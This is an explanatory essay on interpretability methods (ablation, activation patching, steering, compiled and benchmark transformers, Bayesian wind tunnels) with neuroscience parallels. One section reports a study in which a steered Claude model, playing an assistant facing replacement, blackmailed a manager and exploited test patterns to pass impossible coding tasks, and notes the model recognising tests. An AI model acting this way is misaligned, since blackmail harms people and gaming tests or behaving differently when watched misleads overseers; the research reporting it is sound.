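*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) extended the localisation test to 20 models. It ablated units selected for reasoning about other people's beliefs, and the models became worse at understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words. This suggests that the two abilities share some units. The control ablated the least active units, which is a weak comparison if ablation means setting units to zero, because units already near zero hardly change. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) had planned more cautious comparisons, with random units as well as inactive ones.

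Random units may not be a demanding enough control either. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits in five models for six tasks, including the two-name task, addition and school science questions. They built some circuits from large components (attention heads and whole layers of neurons) and others from individual neurons. For most tasks, ablating a circuit of large components did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of similar components, so by the usual standard these circuits were important for their tasks.

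But ablating the circuit for one task did about as much damage to other tasks. With one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same layers of neurons, and in the one model Li and Subramani examined closely, the few attention heads that the circuits shared had general-purpose roles. The researchers had zeroed the components, but they reached the same conclusion with mean ablation.

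Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific. Ablating a task's own neurons harmed it much more than ablating another task's neurons did. But the neurons changed from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found that the neurons appearing in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with about 89% for large components. The two methods also identified different circuits for the same task, which suggests that a behaviour may not have a unique circuit.

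Comparing one task's circuit with another's returns to the logic of double dissociation. It is a better control than removing random units because it can detect parts that every task depends on. A car won't start without its battery, but removing random bolts will usually make no difference. If random bolts were the only comparison, the battery would look like a part specific to the journey the driver had planned.

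### What an ablation result means

An ablation result is complete only when it specifies the inputs, the replacement and the measure of behaviour. An example is "On these 500 sentences, replacing head A's output with its average lowers the score of the right name by 1." This shows that the score depends on how A's output varies across those sentences, given how the rest of the model responds to the average. If the replacement were zero, the result would also depend on the constant part of A's output. If head B were also ablated, the same removal of A would lower the score by 3 instead of 1.

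The claim that head A copies names goes further than the ablation result. The score could also fall because A marks where a name should go, or because it supplies a signal that the real name-copying head needs. If A copies names, replacing its activation with one from a sentence whose answer is "Susan" should make the model more likely to write "Susan", whereas if A only supplies a signal that allows copying, the original answer should stay in place. Testing this requires giving the later layers specific information, but an ablation only removes information.

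## Adding activity: from electrical stimulation to steering

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome showed rhesus monkeys a patch of dots, some of which drifted together while the rest moved at random. The monkeys reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets, and got a drink when they were right. On some trials the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, explains that clusters of cells in MT fire faster for one "preferred" direction and slower for the opposite one.

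The current shifted the monkeys' answers towards the preferred direction of the cells it stimulated. A follow-up by Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992), *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, used displays in which the motion was barely detectable, so the monkeys were often unsure and a small added signal could change their answers.

Before switching on the current, the researchers recorded from the cells at each site, so they knew which way the answers should shift. Suppose a monkey sees dots with no overall direction of motion and answers "up" half the time. If stimulating cells that prefer upward motion raises this to 70%, the current might just have nudged the eyes towards the upper target. But if stimulating a second site, where the cells prefer downward motion, lowers it to 30%, the same nudge can't explain both results. A current that only disturbs vision can't explain them either,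 because it would make the answers less accurate without favouring the cells' preferred direction.

*Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys, which again had to judge direction. The effect depended on a site's preferred direction and also partly on how strongly its cells were tuned to depth, even though the monkeys did not have to judge depth. A correct label such as "upward cells" can therefore omit a property that affects the result of stimulation.

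Electrical stimulation is also a crude tool. The current excites a cluster of cells, along with nerve fibres passing through from elsewhere, and the activity then spreads to whatever they connect to. The current also makes neighbouring cells fire together in a pattern that no moving object would produce. Stimulating while the monkey watches real motion should help with this unnatural pattern, because the artificial signal then combines with a natural one.

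Researchers can target the parts of an artificial network exactly, but they can still create activity that the network would never produce by itself.

### Copying an activation between two prompts

One way to keep added activity realistic is to copy it from another run of the same network, which researchers call activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome", and its altered twin "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". A researcher who wants to know which components carry information about the landmark can proceed as follows:

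1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the clean prompt, and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in", the corrupted prompt, and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean prompt.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat this for the other components.

A convenient measure is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". In an invented example, this difference is 5 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt, and 3 on the corrupted prompt after patching one attention head. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

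recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Recovery is below 0 when the patch pushes the answer the wrong way and above 1 when it overshoots.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts above are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching between them doesn't identify the components that handle English or recognise a question about location. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the language. Patching between prompts with "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. Ablating a component can't separate these functions, because it removes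 the component's contribution to all of them.

Patching a component can give high recovery even if that component doesn't compute the answer. Copying the whole residual stream at the landmark's position before the first layer gives a recovery of 1, because it swaps one landmark's name for the other. Copying the residual stream at the last position after the last layer also gives 1, because the answer is already there. The informative patches are between these two points, where they can show which components move the information and where it changes form.

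### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Heimersheim and Nanda call the procedure above denoising. It tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer in a corrupted run. In noising, the researcher puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaced was necessary to keep the answer.

The two can give different results for the same circuit. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron detects the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words.

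Restoring the head's clean output has no effect on the answer, because the neuron then receives "Nobel" but still gets a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", because the saved value already reflects both words. A researcher who only denoised would therefore find the neuron and miss the head. Noising would find both, because noising either one breaks the answer.

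Noising misses components when either of two is enough on its own. The table gives the results for a component C that takes its input from A and B.

| How C works | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | only C restores the answer | A, B or C breaks it |
| C needs either A or B | A, B or C restores the answer | only C breaks it |

The backup heads described earlier resemble the second row, although they compensate for only part of the loss, about 70% in a measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

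A variant called path patching lets a patch reach only one later component. In the Nobel example, the researcher could restore "Peace" in the neuron's input but leave the head's input corrupted, to learn which of them uses the word.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that changing a behaviour by patching some components does not show that those components are *the* mechanism. Other components might have the same effect, and the behaviour might survive without the patched ones. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards justifying the stronger claim.

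Copied activations can also be unrealistic. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the networks that score a language model's answers during training, notes that patching can push activations outside their usual range. A copied value is normal in its original run, but without patching it may never occur alongside the other activations in the new run. For example, one head may signal "Colosseum" while everything around it signals "Louvre".

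### Computing a direction and adding it

In steering, the researcher computes one direction and adds it to the activations on any input, without needing a matching pair of prompts. Researchers often compute this direction by averaging the activations over texts that involve a concept and subtracting the average over other texts.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion without naming it or using a direct synonym. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across emotions. Then they removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, since these presumably have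 little to do with emotion.

With only two numbers in the residual stream, suppose that the average is (83, 64) for stories about desperation and (80, 60) across all emotions. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction with length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). If N is the typical length of the residual stream, steering with strength s changes the activations x to

x + s × N × v

Here N is 100, the length of (80, 60). A strength of 0.05 therefore adds (3, 4), the difference between a typical desperate story and the average one. A strength of 0.5 adds (30, 40), ten times that difference, and probably pushes the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use.

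Before steering, Sofroniew and colleagues checked what the emotion directions respond to, as Salzman's group had done with cells. In one test, they changed only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The readings along the directions varied with the dose, so they didn't depend only on emotional vocabulary.

The test most similar to the monkey experiment concerned preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. They then measured how strongly each activity activated each emotion direction. Activities with higher scores tended to activate "blissful" more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and "hostile" less strongly (−0.74). The researchers used these correlations to predict the effects of steering. Adding the "blissful"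 direction at the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77% of the time.

Across 35 emotions, the correlation in the recordings predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85). This result would be unlikely if steering in any direction made the choices erratic. However, the steering strength was 0.5, ten times the strength that produced the most striking results in the next experiment, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much emotion directions influence choices in ordinary use.

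### Desperation and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also had the model play Alex, an assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company would soon replace Alex, and that the manager in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In a second test, the model had to write a program to sum a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could admit failure or exploit a pattern in the test lists to write a program that passed but gave wrong answers on other lists.

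| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmailed the manager | Exploited the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The programming result depends less on one scenario because it covers seven impossible tasks. The rate of cheating on them rose from about 5% at a steering strength of −0.1 on the "desperate" direction to about 70% at +0.1.

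One objection is that steering might cause blackmail in a way unrelated to how the model would come to it unaided. An engineer can make any aeroplane dive by hanging a weight on its nose, but this doesn't explain why aeroplanes dive. Several of the results are relevant to this objection.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" direction made blackmail less common, so neither disturbance in general nor negative emotion in general explains the increase. These directions are a more demanding control than a random one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the network uses, so adding it may do little even at a strength where most meaningful directions would change the behaviour.

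Testing a range of strengths showed where the effect of steering changed. Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, and then the rate fell. At 0.1 the model often told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" had a similar effect. Someone who tested only the highest strength and counted only blackmail might have wrongly concluded that anger improves the model's conduct.

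The best reply comes from runs without steering. The researchers ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each and found that versions with a higher "desperate" reading tended to produce more blackmail, even when the reading was taken before the model began its answer. The relationship was imperfect and there were only six versions, but the result links natural variation in the reading to the same outcome as steering. The researchers give these readings in standard deviations but steering strengths as a fraction of the residual stream's length, so checking whether a strength of 0.05 stays within the natural range requires a conversion.

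In the programming task, text steered towards "desperate" showed no clear sign of emotion and read like the work of a calm, competent programmer, even when the model cheated. These results do not imply that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on these internal directions.

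### Changing a planned rhyme

In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that a language model plans its rhymes ahead, even though it writes one piece of text at a time. According to the newsletter post *how a llm thinks*, the model selects the rhyming word at the beginning of the line and writes the rest to fit. Anthropic's researchers tested this by changing the planned word. *What's the plan?* (2026) has since compared other language models and found planning circuits similar to those in Anthropic's Haiku model.

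A more recent version of the experiment is in Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic. They look for a direction for each word in the vocabulary, which represents the model's readiness to say that word now or later. To find it, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at one layer would change the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

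J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

The model has a fixed matrix W that converts the final residual stream into a score for each word. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction at the earlier layer that tends to raise one word's score. Averaging over many prompts matters because a direction that raises the score of "fight" in only one sentence might do so for reasons specific to that sentence.

To change a plan, the researchers measure how much of each of two word directions is present in an activation and swap the amounts. If the directions are perpendicular and the amounts are 0.9 for "fight" and 0.1 for "light", they subtract 0.8 of the "fight" direction and add 0.8 of the "light" direction. Everything perpendicular to both stays the same. Because the amounts come from the activation, the size of the change is at least typical of that prompt.

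They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model began the next line, the reading showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After the swap, the model ended the line with "morning light".

The word "morning" is the important change because it comes before the rhyme, so making "light" more likely only at the end of the line would not explain it. The "light" direction may make "morning" more likely by association, without any plan. But a plan fits better with the fact that "fight" was already present at the start of the line before anyone intervened.

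### Testing for a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to argue that language models have something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, this is a proposed system that holds a small part of the brain's activity and makes it available for speech, reasoning and other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they had several rounds of exchanges with the Anthropic team, and that the report changed during this time, partly in response to their questions.

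A workspace should hold the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Before it answers, the word directions show "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

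The "spider" direction might have worked only because it contained a little of "8". To check this, the researchers swapped either the animal or the answer at different layers. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal before retrieving the number of legs.

They also compared the word directions with the rest of what the model represents about a concept. For each concept, they computed an averaged direction, like the emotion directions, and split it into a part made from 16 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They used each part separately to swap one item for another, scaling all changes to the same size.

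| What they swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The two word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part made from word directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The last figure fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values, which stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept there. The remainder is an especially convincing control because it comes from the same concept and receives an equally large push, whereas a random direction would have matched only the size of the push.

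The swaps didn't always work. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or language of a country, and the model gave the answer matching the replacement in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Failures were most common where the original concept had only a weak reading. The model may have been using some other representation in those cases, but a weak reading also produces a small push, which could also explain the failures.

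In the most revealing cases, a swap failed even though the word was clearly present. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a well-known author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages used, the reading for "Spanish" was about equally common in all these tasks. So the same recorded signal drives some behaviours and makes no apparent difference to others, as in the earlier example of a probe that finds information the next layer doesn't use.

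Removing activity gave results consistent with these. When the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every position over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to say, to avoid deleting the answer itself. The removal also made models use far less language of experience when asked to describe their stream of consciousness. Other changes of the same size had almost no effect on this.

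### A path that is normally dormant

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how patching a direction can change a behaviour through a route that the network doesn't normally use, even when the patched value is ordinary.

They consider patching a single direction v instead of a whole component. If a and b are the component's activations on prompts A and B, the researcher replaces b with

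b + (v·a − v·b)v

This gives prompt B the reading along v that prompt A had, and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

Suppose a component has two neurons, with activations a = (2, 0) on the Colosseum prompt and b = (−2, 0) on the Louvre prompt. The first neuron differs between the prompts but has no effect on anything later in the network. The second can move the answer towards "Rome", but it is 0 on both prompts, so the component normally has no influence on which city the model names.

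Now suppose we patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The readings are v·a = √2 and v·b = −√2, so the patch adds 2√2 × v = (2, 2), giving new activations of (0, 2). The second neuron rises from 0 to 2, and the model outputs "Rome".

The researcher has not found the direction in which the component stores the city, although the result makes it look that way. The first neuron differed between the prompts but had no effect on the output, while the second affected the output but was 0 for both prompts. Patching either neuron alone would therefore have done nothing. Patching the whole component would also have done nothing, because it replaces (−2, 0) with (2, 0) and leaves the second neuron at 0.

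Makelov and colleagues found a real instance of the illusion in the two-name task from the previous section. A direction in one layer of neurons seemed to encode where the names stood in the sentence, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the known circuit. They also used the illusion to explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by making a small edit to weights that don't appear to store it. The edit may work by opening a dormant path.

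The mathematics also allows another reading, that the component really does carry the information twice, in two directions whose effects cancel, and that the patch disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every layer of neurons between two communicating parts of a circuit.

Testing random directions and a range of strengths gives little protection here. A random direction would probably miss the dormant neuron, so the diagonal one would look special by comparison. Adding more of the diagonal direction would also raise the second neuron steadily and produce a smooth curve. Even the value along v is natural, because the researcher copied it from a real prompt. The value of 2 on the second neuron is unnatural, so a check has to look at the parts of the activation that later layers read. Patching the whole component is a simpler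 check.

The danger is greatest when a computer searches for the direction that changes the output most, as in the two-name case. A difference between averages, like the emotion directions, is less at risk because a dormant neuron's activity hardly differs between the averages. In the example the difference is (4, 0), and adding it has no effect on the answer. Adding a large multiple of a direction could still magnify a small dormant part. The objection applies more directly to the word directions in the workspace experiments, because they come from effects on the output. But those experiments changed the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely. Makelov and colleagues found a direction there for the position of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments on the circuit.

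### When removing and adding disagree

Neuroscientists had already combined both kinds of evidence for area MT. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that damaging the area impairs monkeys' judgements of direction, that its cells are sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance, and that stimulating those cells changes the monkeys' answers. Each result covers a weakness in another. Damage might have impaired some general ability, but that would not explain why stimulation pushes the answers towards the cells' preferred direction. Nor would an unnatural effect of stimulation explain why damage impairs performance.

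Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a part's normal contribution, while adding activity tests whether a particular signal is enough to produce the behaviour with the rest of the network in place. The neuron in the Nobel example can restore "Prize" only because later layers still turn its activity into a word.

| Removing the part | Adding its signal | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| breaks the behaviour | produces it | the part carries information that the behaviour uses |
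| breaks the behaviour | does nothing | the part needs a partner, or supplies a steady background |
| does nothing | produces it | a backup takes over, or the added signal uses a dormant path |
| does nothing | does nothing | the part plays no role on these inputs, or matters only in combination |

The second row describes both the head that copies "Nobel" and Yavuz's "capital city neurons". A researcher can tell the two explanations apart from the recordings, because the head's activation changes when the word changes, while Yavuz's neurons stayed almost constant. For a part like the head, the next step is to restore it together with other components and see whether the answer returns.

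The third row is harder to interpret because the part may be important or the finding may be an illusion. A name-mover head with a good backup can look the same as the two neurons in the dormant-path example, because deleting either changes little and patching either changes the answer. But in an ordinary run, the head adds to the right name's score, while the two neurons add nothing to either city's. So before interpreting the patch, a researcher should measure what the part contributes without any intervention, then ablate it together with its suspected backups. If the behaviour still doesn't change, the patch has probably shown a way to control the network rather than how it normally works.

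## Experiments on systems whose workings are known

Researchers who ablate or patch part of a language model can't check their interpretation of the result against a full account of how the model works, because nobody has one. They can test the same methods on a known-answer system, whose correct output or internal workings they already know. The Wright brothers similarly checked their wind-tunnel balance on wings with published figures.

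Knowing a system's workings is more useful for checking an explanation of it than knowing its correct outputs. The designers of a pocket calculator know which part adds and which part stores numbers, so they can check a stranger's account of the parts. Someone with only the calculator and a table of correct sums can check its answers, but not an account of how it gets them.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

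Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods from neuroscience on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. Its transistors, which are tiny switches, form logic gates, and the gates form larger units that add or store numbers. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

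They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked which of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred each stopped one or two. No part of the chip is devoted to a game. Each transistor helps with some small operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation at a point where the others don't. A researcher who reasoned as neurologists often do about lesions might therefore be wrong to call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

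The recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as a cell in the visual cortex might, although their function is not to detect brightness. An analysis of patterns shared by many transistors did better, picking out the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognise these only because they already knew the design. They concluded that the methods found structure in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

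One reply is that the games were badly chosen behaviours. Each uses nearly everything the chip can do, so asking which transistors Donkey Kong needs is like asking which brain cells a person needs for a day at work. Lesions might have revealed more if the experimenters had tested simpler behaviours, such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory. This seems right, but choosing such behaviours requires knowing roughly what the chip does, and neuroscientists often don't know this about a brain.

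Another reply is that a microprocessor is too unlike a brain. It carries out one instruction after another on the same few circuits, and a single broken switch can stop it, whereas a brain has billions of cells working at once and usually keeps working after losing a few. A method could therefore fail on the chip and still work on a brain. The study is strongest as a warning against inferring that a part is for a certain behaviour because disabling the part stops only that behaviour. That inference gave a wrong answer on the chip, where anyone can check it.

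### Lindsay's proposal

Grace Lindsay proposed artificial neural networks as a closer substitute for the brain in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022). She argued that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools quickly find what they are looking for, and that they should test these tools on networks trained to see, remember or control movement. Such networks are roughly similar to brains and can perform complicated tasks.

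Lindsay's proposal replaces the microprocessor, whose workings are fully known, with a trained network, which is more like a brain but does not come with a plan of its workings. The tester therefore needs another standard of success, such as whether the tool's account predicts what will happen when someone changes the network. Lindsay thought that testing the tools would also force neuroscientists to decide what they mean by understanding.

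### Transformers built from a program

Researchers can build a transformer whose workings they already know by writing the program first. *Tracr*, a tool published by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the components of a transformer. An instruction that combines information from several positions becomes an attention head, and one that changes the value at each position separately becomes a layer of neurons. Tracr also gives each of the program's variables its own directions in the residual stream.

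For example, a program might calculate what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the transformer that implements it, a layer of neurons writes 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else. Then an attention head averages these marks over the positions so far. For the text "x a x x", the results are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Anyone who analyses this transformer correctly should find that one layer marks the letter and one head takes the average.

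Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Their variables don't overlap and most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on a network that uses superposition. Choosing the right components can be difficult even in a compiled transformer. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, used Tracr to show that which directions a researcher treats as components determines whether measuring them one at a time is enough or measuring pairs is also necessary.

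*InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, tried to make networks with known circuits more realistic. Its transformers get their weights through training that pushes them to follow a chosen program. The training procedure runs two inputs through both the program and the network. It copies one variable from the program's first run into its second, does the same with the corresponding activation in the network, and adjusts the weights until the network's output changes as the program's does. It also copies activations between runs in components that should play no part, and penalises the network if its output changes. The finished network has a known circuit and weights more like those of an ordinary transformer.

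Researchers can then score methods that look for circuits. Suppose a network has 100 connections, of which 10 belong to the circuit, and a method picks out 12, including 8 of the right ones. It has found 80% of the circuit and wrongly included 4 of the other 90 connections, or about 4%. Nobody could calculate either figure without knowing the true circuit. *MIB*, a larger benchmark from 2025, scores methods in this way on a network from InterpBench. It also includes ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, so there it can only measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

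A network trained to follow a given program may not resemble one that learned its own algorithm, so a high score on InterpBench is encouraging but not decisive evidence for an interpretability method. Failing to find the circuit there counts against a method unless there is a good explanation.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues know what their networks should output, but not how the networks compute it. In their training tasks, the Bayesian wind tunnels, the ideal probabilities come from Bayes' rule. To revise beliefs, the rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

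There is good reason to expect a network to approach this answer, because training penalises it by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct symbol. The average penalty is lowest for a network that gives every symbol its true probability given the evidence so far. This holds for any type of network, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular one can reach the ideal. The experiments test whether a transformer with a few million weights can do so in practice.

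The first version of the paper appeared on 27 December 2025 and the second on 7 January 2026. Both used two tasks, and according to the second version's abstract, the results explained "the necessity of attention". A later version, also from 2026, uses four tasks and two more types of network, and its new results contradict that claim.

### Twenty symbols

In the first task, a hidden rule called a bijection pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The network receives the pairs one at a time and has to predict each output before it appears. For each new input, the outputs already used are impossible and the remaining ones are equally likely.

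The researchers compare uncertainty using entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is the probability of one symbol. If m symbols are equally likely, this comes to log₂ m bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. Before prediction number k the network has seen k − 1 pairs, so 20 − k + 1 outputs remain and the ideal entropy is log₂(20 − k + 1).

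| Prediction | Outputs still possible | Ideal entropy (bits) | Fall since the previous prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 4.32 | – |
| 2nd | 19 | 4.25 | 0.07 |
| 11th | 10 | 3.32 | 0.14 |
| 18th | 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 19th | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The error is the average absolute difference between the network's entropy and the ideal entropy. A transformer with six layers and 2.67 million weights had an error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections.

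The model can't have memorised the test bijections. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible bijections, and training used 9.6 million sequences (150,000 steps of 64 sequences each). The chance that even one of the 2,000 test bijections appeared in training is less than one in 100 million.

Two statements about this result are wrong in the second version, and Agarwal and colleagues repeat both in the later one. One is that the ideal entropy "shrinks by one bit whenever a mapping is revealed". The table shows that the first pair removes only 0.07 bits. A pair removes a whole bit only when it halves the possibilities, which happens when two outputs are left and the network learns which is right. If every pair removed one bit, the 18 pairs before the nineteenth prediction would remove 18 bits, but the entropy starts at only 4.32 bits. The formula in the paper is correct, so the error doesn't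 affect the measurements. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, correctly describes the steps as small at first.

An error of 0.003 bits is some 6,000 times as large as single-precision numerical noise (the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic), not smaller than it, as the other statement claims. Near 4, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. A better comparison is with the smallest step in the staircase, 0.07 bits. The network's typical error is about a twenty-fifth of that, so the network is accurate enough to tell 20 remaining outputs from 19.

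### Hidden states

The second task, which uses a hidden Markov model, requires the network to update its estimate of something that keeps changing. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and must infer which state the process is probably in.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state 90% of the time. It produces the symbol "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts at fifty-fifty and sees a "1" calculates 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, so the probability of A is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The process may change state before the next symbol, which lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "1" raises it to 0.592/(0.592 + 0.052), or about 0.92. This repeated calculation is called the forward algorithm.

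Agarwal and colleagues use a process with five states and five symbols, and draw new probabilities for every sequence. A header gives these probabilities, both for moving between states and for the symbols each state produces. The transformer was trained on sequences with 20 predictions, and its average error on new sequences of the same length was only 0.000075 bits.

The description of this experiment is inconsistent about whether the network predicts the hidden state or the next symbol, which affects how impressive the result is. A network trained on the hidden states learns to label them as any classifier learns its categories, but one trained only on symbols has to discover the states. The header, as described, also omits the probabilities of the starting state, which the ideal calculation needs. A network that had to estimate them would probably miss the ideal by much more than 0.000075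 bits, so either the ideal calculation averages over them or the network gets them in some other way.

The network's size is also uncertain. The paper reports 2.68 million weights, but a transformer with the stated nine layers and 256 numbers at each position has about 9 × 12 × 256², or 7.1 million. The larger figure would explain why the researchers call another transformer, with 2.7 million weights, "smaller". That transformer's error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times the first network's.

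### Is attention necessary?

The later version compares four types of network. An LSTM, an older design, reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory. Mamba also keeps a running memory, but selects what to store more flexibly. Neither has attention heads. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists only of layers of neurons. The comparison also includes an associative recall task, in which a network is given 16 pairs of symbols and must then produce the partner of one of them.

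| Network | Error on bijections (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Correct in associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

A network without attention can solve the bijection task almost as well as a transformer, and Mamba does better than the transformer in this comparison on hidden Markov models. The earlier versions compared the transformer only with an MLP, whose failure made attention look essential. It is a common mistake to conclude that a component is necessary because one alternative without it failed.

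Agarwal and colleagues now explain the results by dividing Bayesian inference into three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs forward as the hidden state changes, and looking up stored items by their content. On this account, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first. They acknowledge that other training settings might narrow the gaps. Mamba scored 97.8% in associative recall, so it is more accurate to say that it struggles with the task than that it fails. Mamba's win on hidden Markov models depends on which transformer it is compared with, because the one with an error of 0.000075 bits beats it easily.

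The test may have been unfair to the MLP. According to one passage, the MLP received the whole sequence so far, but according to another, it processed each position on its own. If the second description is right, its input did not include the evidence, and no network could have succeeded.

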